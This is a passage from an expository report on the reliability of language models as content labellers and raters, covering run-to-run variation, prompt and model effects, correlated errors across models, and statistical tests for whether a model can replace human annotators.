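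A model usually gives the same label when it is run again on the same prompt, but not always. Computers round when they add, so a long sum comes out slightly differently when the order of the numbers changes. Companies that run models process many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect the order of addition. The computation may be repeatable for a given batch, but customers do not control which batch their request joins, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains. The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two nearly tied labels the model chooses, according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026).

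Labels are unstable mostly on borderline items. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran the same questions through four small models, varying the other questions processed alongside them. Token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 moved noticeably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. They suggest that a team could estimate how unstable a label is from the probabilities in a single run.

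A label that stays the same across runs can also hide a model's uncertainty. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o 100 times which of two businesses was more likely to succeed. The probability it gave to business A ranged from 0.68 to 0.92, and they report that this range persisted at a temperature of zero. Every value was above 0.5, so a team that looked only at the most probable label would have seen "A" 100 times and no sign of the uncertainty.

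Organisations can get exactly repeatable results, but at lower speed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode that makes results independent of the batch and reduces speed by about 34% on average. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) sent requests one at a time and found that the answer can also change when a server reuses stored work from an earlier request that began with the same text. Model raters are especially exposed to this, because every prompt may begin with the same long procedure.

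How often labels change depends heavily on the set-up. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) had models repeatedly choose the better of two chatbot answers, and swapped the order of the answers. These are four of its results on a test set called JudgeBench.

| Model | Agreement with its own repeat verdicts (alpha) | Verdicts that changed when the answers swapped places |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.979 | 36.7% |
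| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.978 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.974 | 2.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.896 | 38.0% |

The first three models look equally reliable on repeat runs, but one of them changed more than a third of its verdicts when the same two answers were shown in reverse order. A moderation prompt has no pair of answers to swap, but the order of its contents can still affect the labels. When He and colleagues reversed the entries in a codebook, a fifth of their models' labels changed.

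*Rating Roulette* (2025) found much lower repeatability. On the MT-Bench test set, the most reliable model it tested, a version of Qwen 3, reached an alpha of only 0.563 over three runs and gave the same judgement all three times in 61.3% of cases. In the 2026 study, Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 on MT-Bench. Differences in model size, settings or question format could explain the gap, so an organisation cannot rely on a published figure for its own task.

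### A person's repeat labels and a model's

Few studies have had both a person and a model repeat the same labelling task. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels, such as "disruption" or "negotiation". The expert did this three times for each myth, with gaps of five weeks to ten months. Three models did it ten times each in fresh sessions.

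The expert's labels agreed with their own earlier ones at a kappa of only 0.17 to 0.29, depending on the myth. The models' kappas were between 0.50 and 0.85. The expert had invented the labels, so unfamiliarity does not explain the low scores. The changes were not random either, since in two of the myths the expert tended to start the same label one passage earlier or later than before, as if sure of the order of events but unsure where each one began.

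Shvets warns against comparing the two sets of numbers directly, because the models' runs were almost simultaneous. A long gap should not affect an unchanged model, which has no mood and no memory of the earlier session, but it gives the company that runs the model time to change it. The study also had only one human reader, and neither the reader nor the models received definitions of the labels, so it has little bearing on how people or models would behave under a 300-line procedure. Its results do fit the earlier relabelling studies, in which people often disagreed with themselves, and they show that models given a vague task can change many of their labels within a short time.

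### Separating the sources of variation

Rerunning one prompt on one model shows only how much the labels vary between runs. *Generalizability theory*, a method from educational testing, estimates several kinds of variation at once and predicts which are worth reducing. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) explains the method with simulated data, so its numbers are not evidence about real models.

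In the example, 120 learners of English write to a professor to ask for more time on an assignment. Three models score each message from 0 to 5 for appropriateness. Each model scores every message five times with each of four wordings of the same instructions, which makes 7,200 scores.

The analysis begins with a *mixed model*, a statistical model that treats each score as a sum of separate effects:

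score = overall mean + item + wording + model + (item × wording) + (item × model) + (wording × model) + (item × wording × model) + run

The item effect is how appropriate the message is, which is what the scores are meant to measure. The model effect is how strict a particular model is overall, and it corresponds to level noise among people. The item × model effect arises when models rank the messages differently, and it corresponds to pattern noise. The run effect corresponds to occasion noise.

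The software then estimates how much each effect varies. Kishore's variance components are:

| Effect | Variance |
|---|---|
| Item | 1.089 |
| Wording | 0.053 |
| Model | 0.077 |
| Item × wording | 0.052 |
| Item × model | 0.154 |
| Wording × model | 0.009 |
| Item × wording × model | 0.072 |
| Run, with anything unexplained | 0.108 |

Everything except the item component is error. Averaging reduces each kind of error in proportion to how many wordings (Q), models (M) or runs (R) the average covers:

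error = (wording + item × wording) / Q + (model + item × model) / M + (wording × model + item × wording × model) / QM + run / QMR

The *dependability* of a score is the item variance divided by the sum of the item variance and the error. With one wording, one model and one run, the error is 0.525, so dependability is 1.089 / (1.089 + 0.525) ≈ 0.67. The same formula predicts the dependability of other designs.

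| Wordings | Models | Runs | Calls per item | Dependability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 0.90 |

Five runs of one prompt on one model cost more than running two wordings on each of two models, and improve the scores much less. Repetition reduces only the last term of the formula, which is already small.

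A team that checked only repeat runs would have found a median alpha of 0.93 and concluded that any single set-up was excellent. That figure is so much higher than 0.67 because repeat runs use the same model and wording, so the peculiarities of both are counted as real properties of each item. If the team needs only to rank items, the coefficient rises to 0.74, because overall strictness doesn't affect the ranking. Strictness does affect a moderation team's decisions about whether a post breaks the rules.

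The theory cannot detect an error that every model shares. Kishore built a preference for long messages into all three simulated models, and the analysis counted it as variation between items. Kishore could see the preference only by comparing the models' scores with simulated human scores.

In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) applied the method to real scores that two trained examiners and seven models gave to 120 essays in Chinese. The examiners were more reliable overall, and combining human and model scores improved reliability. Some of the models are as old as GPT-3.5, so the examiners' advantage may be smaller over newer models.

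### Which model does the labelling

The choice of model can affect real safety labels far more than the wording of the prompt. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), three models judged whether 141 chatbot responses were safe. The responses came from AILuminate, a benchmark that covers hazards such as hate speech and self-harm. MLCommons, which publishes the benchmark, funded the work.

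Messing broke down the uncertainty in the overall safety rate by source. The choice of model rater accounted for 43.8% of the variance, disagreement between raters about particular items for 16.7%, and differences between items for 20.8%. Prompt wording and differences between repeat runs each contributed less than 0.5%. The three terms involving the rater made up 73% of the variance with the full panel and at least 68% when Messing removed any one rater, so the pattern did not depend on a single odd rater.

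About 94% of the responses were clearly safe, and the raters disagreed mainly over the rest. Some raters were stricter than others about what counts as an adequate refusal.

Messing used these components to project how different designs would affect the standard error, which measures how far an estimate is likely to be from the value being estimated. Using three prompts and three raters instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three raters and eight repeats would cost 120 times as much as the basic design but reduce the standard error by only another 5%.

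Labelling more items does not solve the problem. In a separate test on human votes about chatbot answers, Messing calculated 95% confidence intervals from one prompt and one rater. With 2,000 items, the intervals contained the average result across all prompts and raters only 78% of the time. Adding items narrowed the intervals but left them centred on the result from that one prompt and rater.

The best model also depends on the task. Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024), in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, tested seven models on nine kinds of text. DeepSeek-R1 agreed with expert labels at a kappa of 0.744 when identifying where a customer service dialogue breaks down, compared with 0.223 for OpenAI's o3-mini. But o3-mini was the best of the seven at identifying which attributes a product review mentions.

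### Why wording matters in some studies and hardly at all in others

Messing's figure of under 0.5% for prompts seems to contradict Camuffo and colleagues' finding that design choices moved results by 12 to 85 percentage points. They changed one part of the set-up at a time and measured how often a model preferred business A.

The 85-point shift came from telling the model to answer as an environmental activist instead of as the business's founder, which changes the question. Messing allowed only prompts that kept the task, the rubric and the answer format the same. By that standard, the fair comparison in Camuffo and colleagues' study is between paraphrases. Replacing words with synonyms moved the result by about 3 points, which could be chance, but rearranging the clauses moved it by 8 to 28 points.

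Even 28 points is far larger than 0.5%, and several differences between the studies help explain the gap. Camuffo and colleagues used a single pair of businesses and gave the model no rubric for what makes success likely. Most of Messing's items were clear, and rewording a prompt rarely changes the label on a clear case. Messing also measured the effect on an average over all the items, in which changes in opposite directions cancel out.

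Messing's small figure also leaves out part of the effect of wording, because it covers only changes that make all the raters stricter or more lenient together. Wordings also affected the raters differently, and this wording × rater term made up 12.4% of the variance. The shares describe an average over five wordings and three raters, which divides the wording × rater term by 15 but the rater term by only 3. Undoing the division gives 12.4 × 15 = 186 for wording × rater and 43.8 × 3 = 131 for the rater. An organisation with one prompt and one model might therefore find that the interaction between them matters more than the choice of model alone.

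Clear instructions reduce the variation between prompts. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, gave small models ten versions of a bare prompt and ten versions of one that stated the task and the possible labels. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied by 20 to 30% across the bare prompts and by only 2 to 3% across the clear ones. The benefit was less dependable when the models sorted texts into categories, and on news articles the clear prompts sometimes gave lower accuracy than the bare ones. Adding two worked examples for each label helped more consistently.

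Cheng and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between putting detailed guidelines in the system prompt and putting them in the user's message. They think precise guidelines leave little for clever prompting to improve. But accuracy can stay the same while individual labels change. When Majumdar and colleagues gave models more of Bluesky's policy, the labels that changed tended to change to a neighbouring label, such as from "rude" to "threat". Such a change would still matter to a platform that treats threats more severely than rudeness.

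A careless prompt can greatly increase the variation between prompts. One of Messing's prompts for a multiple-choice test omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, and the software cut many responses short. Messing excluded this prompt, but counting those responses as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts to 70%. The answer format can also change a model's labels. When Camuffo and colleagues asked for yes or no, GPT-4o-mini almost always rejected the statement that business A was better, but it leaned towards accepting the same statement on a five-point scale.

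### Conclusions that change with the configuration

Organisations also use labels to draw conclusions, for instance about whether harassment has fallen since last year. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested how often the choice of model and prompt changes such conclusions. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets with 18 models and used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. A typical hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one that human labels supported.

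Labels from the best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses, and labels from small models did so for half. Missing a real difference was more common than finding a false one. Errors were most likely when the result was close to the threshold for statistical significance, where changing a few labels is enough to change the conclusion. Mistakes in the human labels may explain some of the 31%, but they would not explain why different models and prompts disagreed with one another.

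By choosing among the models and prompts in the study, a researcher who wanted a particular result could have made a difference appear for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed. The researcher could also have reversed the direction of the difference for 68.3% of the hypotheses where there was one. Readers of the published result would not be able to tell. A platform that reports its own harassment figures has the same freedom unless it commits to a model and prompt before seeing the results.

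Baumann and colleagues attributed less than 1% of the variation they could explain in this risk to prompt choices, compared with 21% to the task and 8% to the model's accuracy. No style of prompt was much safer than another on average, but the choice of prompt could still change a particular conclusion.

### When the model is replaced

A team often cannot keep using the same model, even if it leaves its prompt unchanged. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the fifteen models it named were no longer available when rechecked on 17 August 2026. At least seven of the ten had become unavailable on the same day in July.

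A newer model from the same company can answer the same question quite differently from its predecessor. When Camuffo and colleagues put their question to six models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose business A in 15% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4 chose it in 80%. The two OpenAI models they tried gave matching results. Results from one ambiguous question are little evidence of how often versions differ in general.

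A model may also change while keeping the same name. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked which topics models refused to discuss and found that refusals changed over time without any announcement. The study could not distinguish deliberate changes from ordinary variation between runs, and neither can customers whose labels start to drift.

Cheng and colleagues (revised April 2026) propose preparing a substitute for a commercial model in advance. They suggest an *open-weight* model, which a company cannot withdraw from someone who has downloaded a copy. For every task where a commercial model matched the expert labels most often, they found at least one open-weight model with no statistically detectable difference in how often it matched them.

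This is encouraging, but a few hundred texts per task can be too few to reveal a difference of several percentage points. Equally accurate models can also give different labels. Two models that are each right on 80% of yes-or-no items could disagree on as many as 40% of them if their mistakes don't overlap. A platform could therefore remove a post this week that it would have accepted last week, even though its accuracy had not changed.

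Camuffo and colleagues recommend recording the exact version of a model and keeping a fixed set of items to relabel whenever the version changes. This reveals changes in the labels before they reach users, though someone still has to decide which of the new labels are better than the old ones.

### Which human noise a fixed model removes

If a platform replaces its whole team of reviewers with one version of one model and one prompt, level and pattern noise disappear because there is only one reviewer. Most occasion noise also disappears if each request contains a single post and earlier posts cannot affect the label. Labels still vary between runs, mainly on borderline posts.

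The platform still has a level of strictness, though, which now depends on the engineer's choice of model and prompt. Another engineer could have made equally reasonable choices and got different labels. Differences between reviewers used to average out across posts, but every post now goes through the same model and prompt, so if that set-up is too strict or too lenient, the labels are biased in that direction.

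In Kishore's example, this change can easily look like an improvement. If the organisation declares that it cares only about its three models, the item × model differences stop counting as error. With four wordings and three models, dependability then rises from 0.90 to 0.96, although the scores are the same. The higher figure correctly describes how well the scores capture the judgement of those three models, but not how well they would match another competent panel.

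In moderation, it may be worth replacing the variation between reviewers with one model's bias, especially if engineers can study and correct that bias, as Willner hoped. When a reviewer removes a user's post, it doesn't help the user that a more lenient reviewer, who never saw it, would have kept it. In search rating, much of the variation between people cancels out when Google averages their ratings, but one model's bias would remain in the average however many pages it rated.

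## Whether consistency and agreement justify replacing people

A model can label posts more consistently than reviewers do without labelling them more accurately. One that marked every post "safe" would be perfectly consistent and would never catch a violation. People who favour replacing reviewers with a model often treat its more consistent labels as better. They reason that when two reviewers label the same post differently, at least one has made a mistake, so a rater that varies less must make fewer mistakes.

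Consistency still matters because labels that change at random can't capture much of what the procedure's owner means to measure. Camuffo and colleagues apply to model raters the standard content analysis rule that reliability, which means getting the same result on repeated trials, is a prerequisite for validity. But consistent labels can still be wrong, so an organisation also needs to know how often they are right.

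### Bias and noise in one formula

When raters give scores, their average squared error has two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + noise variance

The formula applies to a single item scored many times, either by different raters or by the same one. Bias is the gap between the average score and the correct one. Noise variance is how widely individual scores spread around their average.

In the earlier example of raters scoring posts for harm on a ten-point scale, the total noise variance was 2.17. Suppose a large team has that much noise and no bias, so that one person's score has a mean squared error of 2.17. A model with a noise variance of 0.1 that scores every post one point too high has an error of 1² + 0.1 = 1.1, about half as much. If the model scores every post 1.5 points too high, its error is 2.35, which is worse than one person's, although the model is just as consistent as before.

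Averaging the scores of three people picked at random from the team divides their noise by three and brings the error down to 0.72, lower than either model's. Averaging three runs of the first model only brings its error down from 1.1 to 1.03, because every run has the same one-point bias.

A model can also score some posts a point too harshly and others a point too leniently. Its average bias across all posts can then be zero even though each score is wrong, and running the model again will not correct these errors. The calculation therefore has to be done item by item.

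### One person, three people and a model

Yes-or-no labels work in a similar way. Suppose 1,000 posts each have a correct label, and a person mislabels 15% of them at random. Three people who make their mistakes independently produce a wrong majority only when at least two of them are wrong about the same post:

3 × 0.15² × 0.85 + 0.15³ ≈ 0.061

A model mislabels 10% of the posts, and it is always the same 10%.

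| Who labels the posts | Wrong labels out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| One person | 150 |
| Majority of three people | 61 |
| The model, run once | 100 |
| Majority of three runs of the model | 100 |

The model makes fewer mistakes than one person but more than the panel. Using it would therefore reduce mistakes on a platform that has one reviewer look at each post, but increase them at an organisation that already pays for three labels per item.

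Running the model again also can't serve as an appeal. A second person who reviews all 150 of the first person's mistakes corrects about 85% of them, leaving 22 or 23, while the same model reviewing its own 100 mistakes corrects none. A useful appeal therefore needs a reviewer who makes different mistakes from the first.

But people's mistakes aren't always independent. Both reviewers of the Argentine poem removed it because neither could see the other seven images. Suppose everyone mislabels the same 90 of the 1,000 posts, and each person mislabels another 60 at random. Each person still gets 150 wrong, but the panel now gets about 101 wrong and loses its advantage over the model. A panel of Cisco's raters would have had this problem with piracy, where three of the four people made the same mistake.

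### Mistakes that models share

Using several models could give an organisation the benefit of a panel, but only if the models make different mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items already had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated their majority label as correct.

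Kohli measured the overlap between the models' mistakes with a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of raters and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. If the errors are unrelated, ρ is 0 and nine raters count as nine independent votes. If the raters always err together, ρ is 1 and they count as one. The nine models had a ρ of 0.391, so they counted as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 votes.

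All nine models were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, that would have happened on fewer than one item. When all nine gave the same label, it was right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent raters. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single model on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best single model beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that the panel lost through shared errors.

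People share mistakes too, but apparently fewer than models do. Kohli's figures for human raters on the three datasets are between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes. Models this closely correlated could not get much above 3, however many were added to the panel. But the comparison favors people, because their majority label defined the correct answer, so a mistake that most of them made would not have been counted.

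Stronger models don't necessarily make more independent errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two chatbot replies in 400 cases. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to only 1.4 independent ones. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent raters would. Their majority vote was wrong in 6.7% of cases, not much better than the average single model's 8%. If their errors had been independent, it would have been wrong in about 2%.

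Choosing models from different companies did not make their errors less correlated. The correlation was 0.42 across companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. This weakens Berlin and Swanda's method for improving a constitution, which relies on models from different companies to expose unclear rules.

Some of the overlap may come from mistakes in the reference labels. When a reference label is wrong, every model that gives the right answer is counted as wrong on the same case. A model that is right 92% of the time makes only about 32 apparent errors in 400 cases, so a few bad reference labels could noticeably raise the correlation. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the reference labels at random barely changed the correlation among ten weaker raters, but those raters already made many more errors.

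Independence also adds little if it comes from weak raters. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six leading ones, the number of effective votes doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, but the majority vote's accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three models from different companies had reached 93.3%.

A panel of models can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, used 21 combinations of model and prompt. These were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel outperformed each of its members. Errors were more correlated within a model family (0.53) than across families (0.34), so adding a new family contributed more than adding a new prompt.

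Agreement is a poor check on accuracy because raters can make the same errors. The models given Cisco's constitutions may have been unanimous more often than people because they followed the text more closely, or because they misread it in the same way.

### Labels that agree but miss the purpose

Organisations usually want labels for a purpose, such as protecting users or improving a product. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, tested whether models' labels served such a purpose in schools. They gave 16 models transcripts of maths lessons for fourth and fifth graders in the United States and had them rate seven aspects of the teaching. They compared the models' ratings with those of trained experts who had watched the lessons on video, and with each teacher's *value-added* score, an estimate of how much more the teacher's pupils learned in a year than their earlier results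 would predict.

The models' ratings agreed with one another much more than with the experts' ratings. They also varied less between aspects of teaching, as if every question were about how good the lesson was overall. Models whose ratings were closer to the experts' were no better at identifying the classes that learned more, and in many cases were worse.

Hardy and Kim then tried keeping only the ratings on which three models agreed, as an organisation might do to find its most trustworthy labels. This often made the ratings a worse guide to pupils' learning. Giving more weight to models that scored well on tests of teaching knowledge often had the same effect. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the error, so switching models or rewording the prompt would probably not have fixed the problem.

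Value-added scores are noisy and describe a teacher's whole year, while the models saw part of one lesson, so it would not be surprising if even good ratings were only weakly related to the scores. Recordings of real lessons are also rare in models' training text, whereas arguments on social media are common. A platform therefore can't use the study to estimate how far its own labels fall short of their purpose. The study is still a reason to measure outcomes directly where possible, because neither the models' agreement with one another nor their agreement with experts revealed the problem. Hardy and Kim list content moderation among the fields that could have the same problem, because harm to users comes later and is partly invisible.

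A label can also be true and still violate the procedure. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) examines tasks in which raters should record only what a document states. Suppose the task is to record the party a post gives for a politician. The post names the politician but not the party, and the model answers correctly from memory. People who also rely on what they know will agree, so the label would pass checks of both factual accuracy and agreement, even though nothing in the post supports it. The study recommends instructions that tie accuracy to evidence in the document, because a general demand for accuracy encourages the model to fill gaps from memory.

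### Finding and correcting a fixed bias

The worked example partly supports Willner's hope of correcting a stable bias. If a team checks 200 of the 1,000 posts, it should find about 20 of the model's mistakes. If most of those involve jokes between friends, the team can add a rule about such jokes. If the rule removes half of the model's mistakes, the model gets 50 posts wrong, fewer than the panel of three people. One person's 150 mistakes are random, so they have no pattern that a rule could correct.

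Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend dealing with mistakes that several models share by collecting a small set of trusted labels and using it to estimate each model's accuracy and find those mistakes. These labels have to come from somewhere other than the models. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a model evaluates another at least as capable as itself, no method of correcting its bias can cut the number of trusted labels needed by more than half.

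A small set can also miss rare errors. If the model mishandles a kind of post that makes up 1% of traffic, a random sample of 300 posts has a 95% chance of including at least one. If that kind makes up only 0.1%, the chance falls to 26%, but the model would still make a thousand mistakes a day on a platform with a million daily posts.

A team that finds an error may still be unable to fix it. In Casanova and colleagues' experiments, most of the wrong labels stayed wrong even with the added definitions and examples.

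Correction is easiest when the organisation needs only an average. Suppose a model flags 12% of posts as harassment, and trusted labels show that it overstates the rate by 3 percentage points. The organisation can report 9% without knowing which flags are wrong. This could work for a harassment report or for Google's average search ratings, but it doesn't help a user whose post was wrongly flagged.

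### The alternative annotator test

Before replacing human raters, an organisation can check a model on items that people have already labelled. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), on maths tutoring, cites studies that use models' labels without any human validation. Studies that do validate the labels often report the share of items on which the model matches the majority label. A match rate of 80% is hard to interpret, because individual people also disagree with the majority. A *replacement test* therefore compares the model with a person on the same items.

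Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that takes one person out of the group at a time:

1. At least three people and the model label the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them.
2. The researcher sets one person's labels aside. For each item, the researcher compares how many of the remaining people agree with the model and how many agree with the absent person.
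3. The researcher calculates the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
4. A statistical test checks whether the model's share is higher than the person's share minus a margin, called ε. The margin reflects the lower cost of a model. It is 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts.
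5. The researcher repeats this for every person and adjusts for having run several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose the model agrees better with the group on 15 of 100 items, the absent person does on 20, and they tie on 65. Ties count for both, so the model's share is 0.80 and the person's is 0.85. If the person is an expert, the model wins, because the gap of 0.05 is reliably smaller than the 0.2 allowed for experts (p ≈ 0.007 before the adjustment). The model doesn't win on the same labels if the person is a crowd worker, because the limit is then 0.1 and 100 items are too few to show that the gap is smaller than that (p ≈ 0.2). The result therefore depends partly on how much accuracy the organisation would give up to save money.

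Calderon and colleagues tested six models from the time of GPT-4o on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompting. But a model could pass on a whole dataset and still fail on particular questions. For pictures of skin lesions, the models passed on questions about colour but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders. For replies to LGBTQ teenagers seeking support, all the models passed on sensitivity, and all failed on four of the other nine qualities. A moderation team should therefore test each label separately, because a model might label nudity well and harassment badly.

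### Testing whether a model blends in

*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter standard. Its test replaces each person in turn with the model and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha for the group. The model passes only if alpha rises or falls by no more than a set margin. That margin is a fraction of the difference in alpha between two separate groups of people who labelled the same items.

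This is an *equivalence* test, so a model that makes the group much more consistent fails. That makes sense for a descriptive project, which is meant to preserve people's differences, but less sense for a company that wants the model because it varies less.

GPT-4o mini passed the test on film ratings, where average alpha was 0.199 both with and without the model. It failed on the truthfulness of political statements, although average alpha was 0.098 for people alone and 0.100 with the model. It failed because the average was too uncertain to confirm that the difference lay within the margin.

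The political statements also show that replacing one person in a large group can reveal little about the replacement. When the researchers replaced a person with random labels, alpha fell only from 0.098 to 0.090, because the group had 43 people who hardly agreed in the first place. Random labels also failed the test, so failing it doesn't show whether a model is decent or useless.

### Raters who label different items

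Both of these tests need the same people to label many of the same items. Moderation queues and crowdsourcing sites rarely work that way, because each person labels a different selection. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to any set of items that each have at least three human labels, regardless of who gave them. All three designers of the alternative annotator test co-wrote this paper.

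Their test, AltRA-Test, repeats the following procedure several hundred times. The software draws a random sample of items and picks three human labels for each. It calculates their agreement, R_h, usually as Krippendorff's alpha. It then swaps one of the three labels on each item for the model's and calculates the agreement again, as R_m. Each time, it also calculates how much agreement the model may cost:

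margin = c × (k_c / k) × (1 − R_h)

Here k is the number of labels per item, and k_c is the number for which the researchers chose c. With three labels per item, both are 3 and cancel out. The correction matters for larger panels, where swapping one label has less effect. The recommended value of c is 0.1, which lets the model increase disagreement by up to 10%. The model passes if R_m − R_h + margin is above zero in at least about 95% of the repetitions.

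| Agreement among people | Margin | Lowest acceptable agreement with the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

Omar and colleagues chose c using simulations in which they knew the correct labels. With 200 items, 98% of the simulated models that made fewer errors than people passed the test, and under 5% of those that made more errors did. With 100 items, 88% of the better models still passed. They also checked the test on photographs of objects with known labels. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

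They then applied the test to 18 models and 20 datasets. With the standard prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings (35%). With the best of up to five prompting methods for each pairing, models passed in 95 (47%). The second figure is somewhat generous, because keeping the best of several prompts gives a model more chances to pass by luck.

Whether a model passed depended more on the dataset than on the model. Every model passed on star ratings for restaurant reviews. None passed on hate speech, how persuasive an argument is, how lonely a writer sounds, or expert ratings of photo captions. On loneliness, agreement among people was 0.90, and swapping in a model's labels lowered it to between 0.18 and 0.61. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most successful model, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt.

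Most of the pairings failed the test, but 71 passed with the standard prompt. In 49 of those, agreement was higher with the model than without it, so the model was probably a better third rater than another person from the same pool. These 49 cases are evidence for using models.

### Replacing one rater and replacing the team

These tests measure what happens when a model joins a group of people, which is different from replacing the group. In the worked example, a panel of three people gets 61 posts wrong. If the model takes one person's place and its errors are independent of theirs, the panel gets only 48 wrong:

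0.15² × 0.9 + 2 × 0.15 × 0.85 × 0.1 + 0.15² × 0.1 = 0.048

If the model takes all three places, the number rises to 100. The model improves the panel as a third member, but when it is the only rater, nobody can outvote its mistakes and the results are much worse. Three different models would help less than three people if the models' errors are as closely correlated as those Hossain and colleagues measured.

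Passing the test is therefore good evidence for using the model on a panel alongside human reviewers. It could also support replacing a reviewer who works alone, since the model would replace only one person. It doesn't support giving all three places on a panel to the same model, and a company that cites a pass to justify dismissing a whole team is claiming more than the test measured.

### An easier test where people disagree

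AltRA-Test's margin grows as people agree less. This seems fair, because nobody can agree closely with people who disagree among themselves. But it also makes the test easier for a model to pass when the procedure is vague or the raters are tired. If a company clarified a confusing rule, a model that used to pass might fail even though its labels had not become worse.

The test becomes unreliable when human agreement is very low. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, a model that labelled at random never passed when agreement was above 0.1, but it began to pass below that. They recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Five of their 20 datasets fell below this, so some of the passes may mean very little.

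By contrast, a model is less likely to pass the alternative annotator test when people disagree a lot, because it is then hard to tell whether the model or the person left out agrees better with the rest. Calderon and colleagues consider this useful, because researchers may learn from a failure that their guidelines are unclear or their raters unsuitable. A team with low agreement could therefore get opposite results from the two tests, so it should report how well its people agreed alongside the result of either test.

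### Losing a minority view

A model can pass a comparison with human raters by agreeing with the larger group. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical labels, a model that always predicts the majority label gets a perfect score in their comparison. Omar and colleagues simulated two groups of raters with different views. A model that followed the larger group usually passed, but one that followed a much smaller group rarely did, even when it made fewer errors than the human raters by the smaller group's standard.

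They found signs of this in DICES-350, a set of 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people rated for safety. Four models passed when the panels came from all the raters. They then repeated the test within each of 13 groups by age, education, gender and race. Only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed only among Latinx raters, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed in that group and two others.

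These failures were narrow, and a model tested 13 times is more likely to fail once by chance. Latinx raters also agreed with one another more than any other group did (0.25), so the models had the smallest margin there. But three models failed in the same group, and the test on all the raters did not reveal this. A platform that needs its labels to reflect several communities should test the model within each one, which requires at least three labels per item from every community. Separate tests are less necessary for enforcing a single rule, unless the rule requires raters to consider how members of the targeted group would see a post.

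### Hate speech under a more forgiving measure

Ordinary agreement coefficients may be unfair to models on subjective tasks because they count every difference as a failure. In *Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?*, Piot, Otero and colleagues (2025) therefore used *cross-rater reliability*, a method for comparing two groups of raters. It measures how far people agree with models beyond chance, then adjusts for how well people agree among themselves and models among themselves. The adjusted figure estimates how closely the two groups' average labels would match without the noise in each group.

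Three small models labelled posts from one Spanish and two English collections, each with labels from three people. Average kappa between people was 0.78 on the Spanish posts and about 0.50 on the English ones. Mistral Nemo had a kappa of around 0.3 with individual people, while Llama 3.1 and a DeepSeek model were close to zero. Llama and DeepSeek agreed much more with each other, at 0.41 to 0.60, which is another case of models agreeing on labels that people reject. The adjusted measure gave 0.36 to 0.41 for the models as a group.

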